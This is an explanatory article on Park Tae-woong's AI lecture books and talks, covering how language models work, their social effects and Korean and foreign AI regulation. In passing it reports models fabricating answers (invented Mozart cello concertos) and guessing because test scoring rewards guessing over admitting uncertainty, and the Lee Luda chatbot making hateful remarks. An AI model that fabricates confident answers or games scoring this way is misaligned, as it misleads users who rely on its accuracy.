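# Park Tae-woong's lectures on AI, its social effects and its regulation in Korea

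## Who Park Tae-woong is and how the AI lectures came about

Park Tae-woong (박태웅) is a Korean internet executive and former newspaper reporter who explains artificial intelligence (AI) to people outside the field. His book *박태웅의 AI 강의* ("Park Tae-woong's AI Lecture") came out in July 2023, about eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A much longer edition, *AI Lecture 2025*, followed in September 2024. Each chapter is a "lecture", and Park also lectures in person in town halls and theatres. Both the books and the talks begin with how the technology works and end with what society should do about it.

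His main subject is generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code after learning patterns from large collections of examples. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a generative system trained to predict the next piece of text. The lectures aim to build AI literacy, which means knowing enough about how AI works to use it and to judge policy on it.

### From reporter to chairman

Park studied business administration at Seoul National University and began his career as a reporter at the *Hankyoreh*, a national daily. The profile in Kim (김, 2022), *〈오징어 게임〉의 현실판, 대입 사회 안전망에서 해법 찾아야*, an interview for a Korean education weekly, gives the fullest account of his later career. In 1999 he founded Intizen (인티즌), which was meant to be Korea's first "hub site", where people could use many websites with a single ID. He then ran the management support office at AhnLab, the computer security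 company, and headed a web security firm called Jamus. After that he was vice president of the web portal Empas, then of Open Cyber University, and then of the internet company KTH. In 2021 the government awarded him the Bronze Tower Order of Industrial Service Merit for his contribution to information and communications. By March 2022 he chaired the board of Hanbit Media, a publisher.

By the summer of 2025 Park was also chairman of the Noksuh Forum (녹서포럼), a more political post. *Noksuh* is Korean for green paper, a document in which a government puts open questions to the public before choosing a policy. The Asia Business Daily's *Taeung Park, Chairman of Noksuh Forum, to Give 'AI Lecture' in Jangseong* also lists him as head of the "Questions for All Q" project at the Institute for Democracy, the think tank of Korea's Democratic Party.

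None of these jobs was in AI research. Park explains how models work as a well-read outsider, passing on what specialists have found. He can draw on his own experience when he discusses internet companies, which he helped run for two decades.

### "We woke up in an advanced country"

The political half of the AI book continues an argument that Park made before ChatGPT existed. In the summer of 2021 the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development moved South Korea from its developing to its advanced group, the first time it had promoted a country this way. In his book of that year, *눈 떠보니 선진국* (roughly "We woke up in an advanced country"), Park wrote that Korea had grown large while many of its social indicators stayed at the level of a developing country. The business-school dean Suh Yonggu, in *[Viewpoint] Suddenly an Advanced Country* (November 2021), quoted the passage with approval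 and added that Korea ranked ninth in the world by GDP and seventh by exports, but outside the top hundred on fertility, gender equality, elderly poverty, suicide and happiness.

Park's explanation to Kim starts with how Korea grew. For decades the country tried to catch up with Japan, the United States and Germany, and it had little need to ask what to do or why, because those countries had already worked that out. That method no longer works for Korean makers of ships, batteries and chips, which now have nobody left to copy. Park compares a government that still uses GDP as its guide to a person past thirty who keeps measuring their height.

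For Park, an advanced country is one that can define its own problems. He pointed to three well-known terms in Korean policy, "the fourth industrial revolution", telemedicine and the smart city, and said that no government document properly defined any of them. In Germany, government, labour and civil society spent about two years debating what the fourth industrial revolution was, what it would do to German society and which way the country should go. By Park's count, Germany still finished four years ahead of Korea.

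That comparison is weaker than it seems, because it only shows when a German discussion ended. Park gave Kim no evidence that German firms or workers did better because of the discussion. Korea also became a leader in several industries without such a debate. Park would presumably answer that catching up is a different task from leading, which is plausible, but one German example does not establish it.

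His main example was schools. He compared Korean university entrance to the television series *Squid Game*. He argued that changing the rules helps nobody as long as losing is ruinous, so the country should build a social safety net before it reforms the exam again. He also complained that schools were raising the future leaders of an advanced country with the attitude and strategy of a backward one. Asked about the new AI courses in schools, he immediately raised the shortage of teachers. Seoul, Gyeonggi and Daegu had about 70% of the informatics teachers they needed, several other regions had under half, and the country's colleges of education produced only about 200 a year in total. Park wanted at least 500, and proposed letting more students transfer into the departments that train them and opening the job to computer engineering graduates.

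Others were asking that year what "advanced" ought to mean. The social critic Park Kwon-il (2021), in *[Column] What makes a nation "advanced"?*, granted that Korea qualified by many measures but argued that the designation meant more than that. Suh's remedy was for politicians, businesspeople and everyone else to build social trust by behaving better. Park Tae-woong puts less weight on character and more on procedure, meaning who gets to frame a question and how long they have to discuss it.

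The last lecture of *AI Lecture 2025* applies this to AI, and its subtitle reverses the earlier title by offering suggestions for not waking up in a backward country. A bookseller translates one of its headings as "A society that does not define justice", but *jeongui* (정의) means both "justice" and "definition", and given Park's earlier argument the heading more likely concerns a society that does not define things. The lecture also repeats the complaint about attitude and strategy, this time about science policy. Park writes that fewer than half of Korean universities have even one basic science department and that talented doctoral students routinely go abroad. He warns that Korea may slip back among the developing countries unless the government gives up the habits of a latecomer. The fifth lecture uses the German debate as the model for making rules on AI.

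### The AI book and its two editions

The 2023 edition was a short book of 240 pages, and its strength was plain explanation. In an extract in The Asia Business Daily's *[A Sip of a Book] An AI Lecture That Couldn't Be Easier*, Park describes asking ChatGPT about Mozart's cello concertos. The program may list five, each with a number from the standard catalogue of Mozart's works, although no Mozart cello concertos exist. Park explains that developers trained the system to produce the most plausible next word, not to tell true from false. A catalogue number makes the answer more plausible, so the program supplies one. Specialists call such a fluent falsehood a hallucination.

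The publisher, HanbitBiz, calls the book a bestseller but gives no sales figure. It also says that the book was selected as an outstanding title for young readers in 2023 and that readers voted it the best book on AI. English versions of the blurb describe the 2023 selection differently. ThriftBooks' *Park's AI Class 2025 [Korean]* has "youth culture book", while another bookseller has "youth education book". "Culture" and "education" probably both translate *gyoyang* (교양), which covers general education and culture.

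The enlarged edition has six lectures. The table paraphrases the contents list in Librairie Coréenne's *Park Tae-woong's AI Lecture 2025*, because that list is a machine translation of the Korean.

| Lecture | Subject | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's arrival in work and daily life | How new media change society; six technology trends |
| 2 | What a large language model is | Pattern-finding, ChatGPT, hallucination, GPT-4 |
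| 3 | Whether AI can become smarter than people | Step-by-step reasoning, open-source models, smaller models, agents |
| 4 | Risks | Monopoly, contaminated data, discrimination, privacy, copyright |
| 5 | Principles and laws | German green and white papers, the EU's AI law, US proposals, the beliefs of AI's leaders |
| 6 | What Korea should do | Korea's response so far, Canada's policy, shared research computing, what the government should and should not do |

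The publisher says the new edition is more than twice as thick as the old one, but its page count rose by three-quarters, from 240 to 420.

Much of the extra length comes from rearranging and updating. The 2023 book opened with ChatGPT and then discussed why people had become so enthusiastic about it. The new edition opens with the six trends, moves the account of ChatGPT to the second lecture, and covers the enthusiasm in one section of the third. Park expects nearly all software to connect to AI, much as PC programs run on an operating system. He expects interfaces to interpret context well enough that people stop sorting and searching for information, and AI to become a partner in every kind of work. He also expects models to handle text, images, video and sound together, and to become cheap and small enough to run on a phone. The last trend is the humanoid robot, which interests Park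 partly because some scientists think a machine needs a body before it can form a model of the world.

The fifth lecture covers the beliefs of the people who run the leading AI companies. Park discusses longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; and effective accelerationism, whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. He calls the people who hold these ideas an "unelected super-elite" and worries that they may come to monopolise ideology as well as the technology.

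Park's emphasis did shift on one technical point, the importance of a model's size. In 2023 he told readers that differences between models mattered little and that the most important factor was scale, meaning more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The 2025 edition describes a strong and "inevitable" trend toward smaller models, because the large ones consume too much. Park cites a training cost of 3.7 trillion won for ChatGPT and the use of 16,000 top-end chips for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The two claims can both be true, since a larger model can be more capable and still cost more than it earns, but someone who read only the first edition would have expected mainly a competition to build larger models.

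Park did not change his view of hallucination. He writes that newer models make fewer such errors, but that developers cannot remove them altogether from current language models. His political position also stayed the same. The first edition already warned of social shocks and called for countermeasures, and he had argued for public debate as early as 2021. The new edition supports that argument with added material on laws and the ideas of company leaders. It appeared on September 30, 2024, before the National Assembly passed Korea's general AI law that December.

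Detailed independent criticism is harder to find than the publisher's praise. The Korean blogger recur read the new edition over two days in March 2025 and gave it three stars out of five in a review titled *박태웅의 AI 강의 2025*. The reviewer liked the book as an introduction, but preferred the author's evident worry about society and his policy suggestions, which other AI books rarely offer. The reviewer also thought that some readers would find the book too thick and that the policy proposals lacked detail.

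This is one reader's opinion, but the published passage on universities supports the second complaint. In it, Park describes a weakness and a danger but doesn't propose a measure, give a cost or identify a responsible ministry. He was more specific about computing teachers in 2022, when he told Kim the size of the shortfall, the number of graduates the country needed and two ways of finding them.

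### The lectures in person and online

Gwangsan, a district of the city of Gwangju, invited Park to speak at its district office on the afternoon of June 30, 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Gwangsan District in Gwangju to Host Special Lecture by Park Taeung* described a talk for public officials and citizens "from a humanities perspective" that would also cover policy, industry and ethics. People could sign up in advance or at the door.

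Park was scheduled to give a lecture called "AI Era: Challenges and Responses" on July 17 in Jangseong, a county in South Jeolla province. It was part of the Jangseong Academy, a public lecture series that began in 1994. People could attend without registering, and the county planned to stream the talk live on YouTube and post a recording later if Park agreed. According to The Asia Business Daily, Park planned to cover what AI is and how it works, its effects on society, and the attitude people need to prepare.

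The lecture follows the order of the book but takes only an afternoon. In some ways this format suits Park's purpose better than print. It reaches people who would never buy a 420-page book on AI, and in Gwangsan it brought together local officials, who will have to apply whatever policy Korea adopts, and residents, who will live with it. A speaker can also replace last year's examples, which is useful because the printed edition covers models only up to mid-2024.

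The policy half loses the most in a single talk, because explaining language models to newcomers leaves little time to compare laws or answer the people who oppose them. Listeners also cannot check figures as they hear them. The Jangseong outline ended with an attitude, while the book's last lecture goes on to discuss what the government should and should not do. Anyone who wants Park's comparison of foreign laws or his list of tasks for the Korean state has to turn to the book's fifth and sixth lectures.

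## What Park says generative AI does to work, information and markets

Park devotes two of his six lectures to how language models work before discussing their risks. He attributes several of the social effects that worry him to how developers build the models.

### A finder of hidden patterns

The second lecture of *AI Lecture 2025* starts with Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an answer by drawing many random samples, then turns to recognizing cats in pictures. Nobody can write rules that cover every cat, so developers show a program large numbers of pictures, compare its guesses with the right answers, and adjust its parameters after each error. The program ends up with a statistical pattern that no programmer wrote, and in this sense Park calls AI a finder of hidden patterns.

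A language model finds such patterns in text. In *AI should be Handmaid of Human and Business*, Lim Heui-seok (임, 2026), a computer scientist at Korea University, gives the example of a Korean sentence that stops after the words for "I", "yesterday" and "rice". Korean puts the verb last, so the next word could be "ate" or "bought". The model assigns each candidate a probability, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Lim describes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as players of a word game.

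Park adds that these systems are good at difficult things and bad at easy ones. In 2024 a model could summarise a contract and then miscount the letters in a word. People judge difficulty by their own effort, but a model's success depends on what its training text contained and how the text was presented to it. Developers cut text into chunks that are usually longer than one letter, so the model never receives the spelling of a word directly. Developers have since fixed many of the failures commonly cited that year.

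In the third lecture, Park asks whether GPT-4 was the beginning of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can match people at most kinds of thinking. He distinguishes speaking from thinking and concludes that GPT-4 is "a completely different form of intelligence". Someone who talks in detail about Mozart's concertos usually knows something about them. The distinction is useful in practice because a reader who assumes the same of a language model will sometimes trust it when they shouldn't.

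### Why hallucination can shrink but not vanish

Park starts from training, in which developers reward plausible text whether or not it is true. The plausible continuation is usually true when the training text covers a subject heavily, but where coverage is thin, the model fills the gap with whatever such answers tend to contain, as ChatGPT did with the Mozart cello concertos. Better training leaves fewer gaps, and in the passages at Librairie Coréenne, Park calls GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, noticeably more reliable than the first ChatGPT. But he also compares the problem to the two sides of a coin. Presumably he means that the same ability produces both new sentences and false ones, so developers cannot remove the false ones without also losing the new ones.

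Sometimes the user supplies the falsehood and the chatbot elaborates on it, because the most plausible reply to a question about an incident is an account of the incident. The Asia Business Daily's *Use Adhesive to Keep Cheese from Falling off Pizza* reprints a Korean example from 2022, in which someone asked ChatGPT about an incident supposedly recorded in the royal annals, when King Sejong, who ruled in the fifteenth century, threw a MacBook Pro. ChatGPT replied that the king had lost his temper while drafting the document that introduced the Korean alphabet, and had thrown both the laptop and the official responsible into a room.

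*챗GPT 등장 이후 인공지능 환각 연구의 문헌 검토*, by Park Dae-min and Lee Han-jong (박 and 이, 2024), reviews 654 computer-science papers on hallucination from the fourteen months after ChatGPT came out. The main remedies included further training on good answers, training on people's ratings of answers, and making the model reason in steps. These are consistent with Park Tae-woong's account because they lower the error rate without changing the model's basic mechanism.

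Kim Seong-beom (김, 2025), a professor at Korea University, also considers hallucination natural in a model that has learned from limited information. He compares the model to a vain professor who is asked a question outside his field and gives the most convincing answer he can. But Kim also mentions a second professor who admits to not knowing, and Park's argument does not rule out a model that does the same.

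Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors worked this out formally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025). They agree with Park about the first stage of training. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot infer it from other facts. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only that stage will get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

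They disagree with Park about what comes next. Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so developers who tune for high scores end up with a model that guesses. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), AI Matters (AI 매터스) told Korean readers that OpenAI blamed hallucination on training and evaluation methods.

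Kalai and his co-authors propose a different scoring rule. The test sets a confidence threshold *t* and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing with less than a 90% chance of being right lowers the model's expected score.

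Alongside the paper, OpenAI published figures showing how much abstaining reduces errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older o4-mini model declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. The two models gave almost the same share of right answers, 24% and 22%. However, in November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which answered more of its questions correctly than any rival, still gave a wrong answer instead of declining in 88% of the cases where it did not answer correctly.

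Park is right that errors persist and that they come from the way the models learn. His claim that they "cannot be eliminated" is too strong for a finished product, because a developer can choose how often it declines to answer, though users may prefer a confident assistant to one that declines to answer half their questions. This qualified claim also supports Park's political argument better than his own does, because a regulator can do little about an unavoidable property of a technology but can reasonably ask a company why it rewards guessing.

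### A layer under all software

Park's most far-reaching claim about everyday life is that AI will become a kind of operating system. Programs would rely on AI to interpret and carry out what users want, just as PC programs rely on Windows or macOS to reach the screen and the disk. His examples from 2024 were Microsoft's Copilot+ PC, Google's Project Astra and Apple Intelligence, all assistants meant for the user's own phone or computer. If he is right, the companies that supply the models will gain some of the power that Microsoft had over PC software, because they can change the price or terms for every program that depends on their models.

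Park wrote that by the end of 2025 there would probably be more software connected to AI than software without it. He returned to the forecast in a third edition, *AI Lecture 2026*. In *AI 폭주시대, 인간은 어떻게 중심을 잡아야 할까*, a review for ZDNet Korea, Kim Ik-hyun (김, 2026) reports that Park opens the book by revisiting all six of the previous edition's predictions, with cases and data, and asking whether AI really took the place of an operating system. Kim thinks it did. Park deserves credit for checking his old forecasts in print, which few writers on technology do.

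Nobody can check whether a majority of software was connected to AI by Park's date, because nobody keeps a census of software. The answer would also depend on whether the count includes old payroll systems and the code in washing machines, and on whether a help button that opens a chatbot makes a program "connected". Surveys can measure something narrower, such as how many firms use AI or ask for it when they hire. *AI, ON!* (2025), from Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi), includes a talk by Kim Jeong-gil of the job site Saramin, who compared job advertisements and CVs from 2022 to 2025. Mentions of AI rose quickly in both, and faster in manufacturing, planning, sales and customer service than in IT. Employers also valued people who could quickly put a publicly available model into a service more than people who could build one. This is close to what Park described, a shared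 layer that other businesses build on, but it does not show that a majority of software had joined that layer by his date.

### Jobs

Park describes AI as a partner in every kind of work, but does not say how many people employers will still want. The contents list and published passages of *AI Lecture 2025* include no employment forecast, and no known interview or talk of his contains one. He may well have discussed the subject with audiences. Evidence about employment is still relevant to his "partner" idea.

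One set of results supports it. A column from UNIST, a science university in Ulsan, describes research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American company. An AI assistant raised the agents' productivity by 14% on average. Productivity rose by 34% among the least skilled fifth and hardly changed among the most skilled fifth. The columnist adds that if beginners can perform like experts, expertise becomes less scarce and less valuable.

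Korean employment figures suggest that a different group, young workers, is losing out. In October 2025 the Bank of Korea reported that people aged 15 to 29 had lost about 211,000 jobs over the previous three years, 208,000 of them in industries highly exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained about 209,000 jobs in the same period, 146,000 of them in the exposed industries. The bank's explanation is that AI can take over the routine, textbook office work that employers used to give to newcomers, but is less able to replace judgement that comes from experience.

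Both findings can be true, since a tool that makes beginners much more productive may also let managers hire fewer of them. But it is impossible to tell from the Korean numbers how much of the fall AI caused. Korea's young population is also shrinking, technology firms cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, and many Korean employers already preferred experienced recruits. Still, the pattern is strong enough to make "partner" seem an incomplete description of AI, especially to graduates who have not yet found a job.

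In July 2025, the Economic, Social and Labor Council promised a green paper on AI and labour policy for October, the Asia Business Daily reported. The council advises the president and brings together unions, employers and officials.

### Search, sources and misinformation

Park discusses AI's effect on information under the heading "The disappearance of the original, the end of the search." A search engine sends people to pages that report or explain something, and those pages earn money from visits. A chatbot answers directly, which saves the reader time, but the reader may never learn who did the work, and the publisher loses a visit. If enough publishers stop publishing as a result, the models will have less new material to learn from.

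The first steps are measurable. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of the Google searches that produced an AI summary, compared with 15% of those that did not. They clicked on a source inside the summary in about 1% of the searches that had one. The two groups of searches also differed in other ways, since Google adds summaries more often to questions that a paragraph can answer. It is harder to show that original work has declined as a result, because newspapers were losing income long before ChatGPT.

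Park also devotes a section of the fourth lecture to five concerns raised by Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models. Marcus had argued in *Scientific American* in December 2022 that these systems could produce misinformation on an unprecedented scale at almost no cost. Making models more accurate helps with hallucination, which misleads users who want the truth, but it does little about propagandists who use models to write many versions of a deliberate falsehood.

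Early fears about AI's effect on elections turned out to be exaggerated. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European elections of 2024, and no sign that they changed a result. But people could also gradually stop believing genuine recordings or become unable to find reliable pages among the machine-written ones, and a count of viral fakes would not measure that damage.

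### Polluted data and taken data

Park's heading "Contaminated data, contaminated results" applies an old rule of computing to systems that learn from the internet. One example is the pizza advice in the Asia Business Daily's title. In 2024 Google's AI summary suggested adding glue to the sauce to keep the cheese on, and readers traced the idea to an old joke on Reddit. The system repeated a real source that it should have ignored, rather than inventing something as in the story about King Sejong, so a model that hallucinated less would not necessarily have done better.

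Pollution can also build up from one generation of models to the next. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rarer parts of human language and eventually produce nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this collapse does not happen if developers keep the original human text and add the machine-written text to it. So the danger depends a good deal on how carefully a company manages its data.

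Discrimination arises in the same way, because a model that learns the patterns in prejudiced past decisions or conversations well will also learn the prejudice, even if no one intends it. An early Korean example was Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman. The start-up Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021 after it made hateful remarks about sexual minorities and other groups. Scatter Lab had trained it on private KakaoTalk messages that people had submitted to another of its apps for relationship advice. The privacy regulator fined the company about 103 million won.

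That case also covers part of Park's last complaint about data, which concerns the right to be forgotten and intellectual property. A search engine can honour a deletion request by dropping a link, but a language model has no entry for a person that its developer could delete, because training spreads what it learned over billions of parameters. The developer can block certain answers or retrain the model, which is expensive. On copyright, writers and artists object that companies copied their work without asking and now sell a substitute for it. Developers reply that a model learns from books much as a student does, and American judges have ruled for both sides.

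### Costs and monopoly

A natural monopoly is an industry, such as water supply, in which one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several can, usually because fixed costs are very high and each extra customer adds little cost. Park applies the term to AI, and the blogger recur reads him as tying the danger to the growing resources that each model needs. Lecture slides from KAIST (2026), the science university in Daejeon, describe the same cost structure, in which a company pays to train the model and build the servers, and extra work after that adds no cost. That last claim is exaggerated, because every answer uses chips and electricity, so a large AI company's bills grow with its customers in a way that a software company's do not.

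Park's figure of 3.7 trillion won for training ChatGPT, about $2.7 billion at the time, probably covers much more than one training run, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research.

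DeepSeek gave that model away, which is the main difficulty for the monopoly argument. Companies that release open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. Park knew this trend well. In his third lecture he praises open-source programmers for building on each other's code, and reports Meta's claim that Llama 3.1 outperformed the leading closed models of mid-2024. Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters, compared with a reported 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. As of late 2026, at least three American companies compete at the top. The best open-weight models come from China and trail the leaders by some months, so businesses that don't need the latest quality have plenty of suppliers.

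Park's point still applies to the most capable models, which only a few companies can pay to train. The free alternatives exist because other rich companies choose to release them, and those companies can stop. Park also criticises OpenAI's secrecy, noting that after GPT-4 it withheld the size of its models, the hardware, the training data and the method, although Altman had said that no single company should own this kind of AI. OpenAI did publish two open-weight models in August 2025, but not its strongest ones. The market is closer to an oligopoly than a natural monopoly, but outsiders still have little say in it.

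The Microsoft episode, which Park places right after his criticism of OpenAI, also fits that description. In March 2023 Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. The newsletter *Platformer*, which first reported the dismissals, quoted an executive who had told the team that its superiors were under great pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. That pressure came from competition. A secure monopolist could have waited, so breaking up the leading companies would not by itself end the haste that Park objects to.

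## Park's case for public rules on AI, and the dispute over Korea's AI Basic Act

If competition pushes AI companies to hurry, the pressure to slow down has to come from outside them. In the fifth lecture of *AI Lecture 2025*, Park argues that it should come from the public, through national laws and international agreements. The National Assembly passed a general AI law three months after the book came out. Critics have since disagreed over whether it requires too much or too little of companies.

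### The unelected super-elite

Park's argument is roughly that AI is becoming part of everything, so it will affect people who never chose to use it. He says a few company leaders and funders decide how it develops, although nobody elected them. In his view, they hold unusual beliefs about the future of humanity, and those beliefs spread along with their products. In the extracts at Librairie Coréenne, he writes that the public is being made to adopt the leaders' ideas "without even knowing it". He adds that the companies say they welcome regulation but resist rules that would burden them. He concludes that binding rules, including international ones, are urgent. He kept the argument in the 2026 edition, where, according to Kim Ik-hyun, he examines the beliefs of the people who run OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI and considers where those beliefs could become dangerous.

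Park cites as evidence an open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Park names three signatories: the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories argued that nobody was planning or managing AI development properly, and that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about it alone. Musk set up xAI that month, and no major laboratory paused its training.

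The letter shows that some insiders share Park's worry about legitimacy, but it is an awkward source for him because it comes from the movement whose beliefs he criticises. The institute has received money from effective altruist donors, and critics such as the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru attacked the letter at the time as a longtermist document.

Longtermists could fairly reply that Park has misread them. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that future people matter morally, that there may be very many of them, and that present choices can affect their lives. These claims don't entitle a company leader to decide for everyone else. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) warns that one group might use advanced AI to lock in its own values permanently, which is close to Park's fear of an ideological monopoly. Effective altruists could add that they publish their reasoning, that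 much of their money buys things like malaria nets, and that groups they fund have campaigned for binding AI laws.

Effective accelerationists oppose such laws. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI leads to deaths that the technology would have prevented. Others in the movement say that big companies can afford licences and audits while their smaller rivals cannot, so regulation would strengthen the companies Park wants to restrain.

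Park is right that some of these ideas have influential followers. Musk called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy". But these beliefs have not always decided what happened. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included two directors with ties to effective altruism, dismissed Sam Altman, and pressure from employees and investors brought him back within five days. Park's conclusion doesn't depend on the beliefs, because a chief executive with no philosophy would have just as much unaccountable power.

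Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, offer a version of the complaint that avoids this difficulty. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, they say they take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme hopes and extreme fears about superintelligence both weaken the governance of AI. They want the debate to focus on accountability.

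### What the companies did in California

Park claims that companies praise regulation but resist its burdens, and he uses a legislative fight as evidence. He cites a letter by "Professor Hinton and others", who wrote that if the risks were really science fiction, companies should have no problem taking responsibility for reducing them. This is almost certainly the letter that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote in August 2024 to support the California bill SB 1047.

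The bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models, yet OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Google and Meta. OpenAI said that Congress, not individual states, should regulate risks to national security, a view a company can hold without hypocrisy. The industry was also divided. Anthropic said after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it.

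Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, the day before Park's book came out. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in a dangerous setting. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It leaves out the vetoed bill's requirements for outside audits and a shutdown capability. The record therefore supports a narrower claim than Park's, that some companies accept a duty to publish their plans but most fight harder against audits and liability.

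### Asking before deciding

Park cares as much about how a government makes its rules as about the rules themselves. After a government receives responses to a green paper, it states its chosen policy in a white paper. The German debate he admires was very probably "Work 4.0", which the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs opened with a green paper in April 2015.

The ministry asked whether everyone would still have work in a digital economy, and under what conditions. It also asked how online platforms would affect jobs, how to protect employees' data, how machines could support the people working beside them, and how much more flexible working hours could become. Unions, employers' associations, companies and researchers responded. The ministry held workshops, took a film festival around the country to draw in the public, and commissioned long interviews with 1,200 people about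 what they wanted from work. The white paper followed in November 2016, nineteen months after the green paper.

After the debate, employers still wanted to relax the eight-hour day and unions still wanted to keep it, so the white paper proposed a limited trial of more flexible hours. The proposal never became law. But the method put the disagreement on record before anyone drafted a bill, and it gave people outside the ministry a chance to change the questions.

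Korea has tried something similar on a smaller scale. The Economic, Social and Labor Council promised a green paper on AI and labour for October 2025, which would have directly tested Park's method, but it is not clear that the council ever published it. A year later, workers were still asking to be included in the discussion. At a parliamentary hearing on October 15, 2026, the lawmaker Kim Sun-min criticised a government study of AI's effects on jobs and daily life for leaving out workers' views. ZDNet Korea reported that the government promised to bring in more labour representatives. In *AI 경쟁 넘어 '사회적 합의'로…국가AI전략위, 유럽과 정책 방향 논의*, Kim Dong-won (김, 2026) describes a September conference where the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates policy, discussed "social consensus" on AI with Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, though this fell far short of a public consultation.

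The obvious objection to Park's method is that it is slow. AI can change a lot in nineteen months, so a government that waits for a white paper may end up regulating outdated technology. The European Union (EU) had this problem. It consulted the public in 2020, received more than 1,200 responses and proposed a law in April 2021, but legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out.

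### Europe's law and the "Brussels effect"

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Companies must also disclose that chatbots and deepfakes are AI, but most other systems face no specific rules. Park presents the law as a sign of where regulation is heading and uses the term "Brussels effect", which the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined for the EU's influence on rules elsewhere. Companies that want European customers have to follow European rules, and selling one product worldwide is often cheaper than making two versions. Other governments then copy the rules, partly because their exporters already follow them. The blogger recur noted beside this passage that Europe could not have managed it without a system of public debate.

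Privacy law supports Park here. Korea strengthened its data protection rules in 2020, and the European Commission recognised them as adequate the following year, which made it easier for companies to move personal data from Europe to Korea. AI rules may not spread as easily, because a company can withhold its products from Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would do this with its next image-reading models. The Commission also weakened its own example in November 2025, when it proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk AI systems by up to sixteen months.

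In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, Yang Seung-yeop (양, 2025) distinguishes a European model of AI law that stresses basic rights from an American one that promotes industry. Yang finds that the Korean Act draws on both but leans towards industry.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

The National Assembly passed the Act on December 26, 2024, after merging 19 bills. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both jointly. The Act took effect on January 22, 2026. The EU passed its law earlier but is phasing in its requirements, so Korean officials call theirs the first comprehensive AI law in full operation.

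Most of the Act deals with research funding, data centres, training and support for companies. The duties in the table fall on businesses that develop AI or offer it in a service.

| Covered by the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | Tell users in advance that the service uses AI; label the output |
| High-impact AI, which can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights | Plan how to manage risks and protect users; publish the main measures and a contact; keep human oversight; make an effort to assess the effect on basic rights |
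| "High-performance" AI, trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life; prepare for safety incidents |
| Large foreign providers with no office in Korea | Appoint an agent in the country |

*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) gives the computing threshold in operations per second, but the threshold is a total for all of training. A common rule of thumb estimates that total by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of text chunks in its training data, then by six. Llama 3.1, whose 16,000 chips Park mentions, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion chunks. That comes to about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above the EU's threshold for extra duties (10<sup>25</sup>) but well below Korea's.

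The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU can fine a company €35 million or more for the worst violations, about two thousand times as much. The Ministry of Science and ICT also announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year, so it will impose none before January 2027.

### The Act by Park's standards

Park does not appear to have published a judgment of the finished Act. The comparison that follows applies standards from his book, but it is not his.

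The Act does poorly on procedure. The legislature combined bills its members had already written, and no green paper came first. The public could comment on the ministry's detailed rules late in 2025, but by then the main choices were already law. A member of AI Civil Action, a coalition of environmental, women's and digital rights groups, says in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)* that the law-making process excluded civil society.

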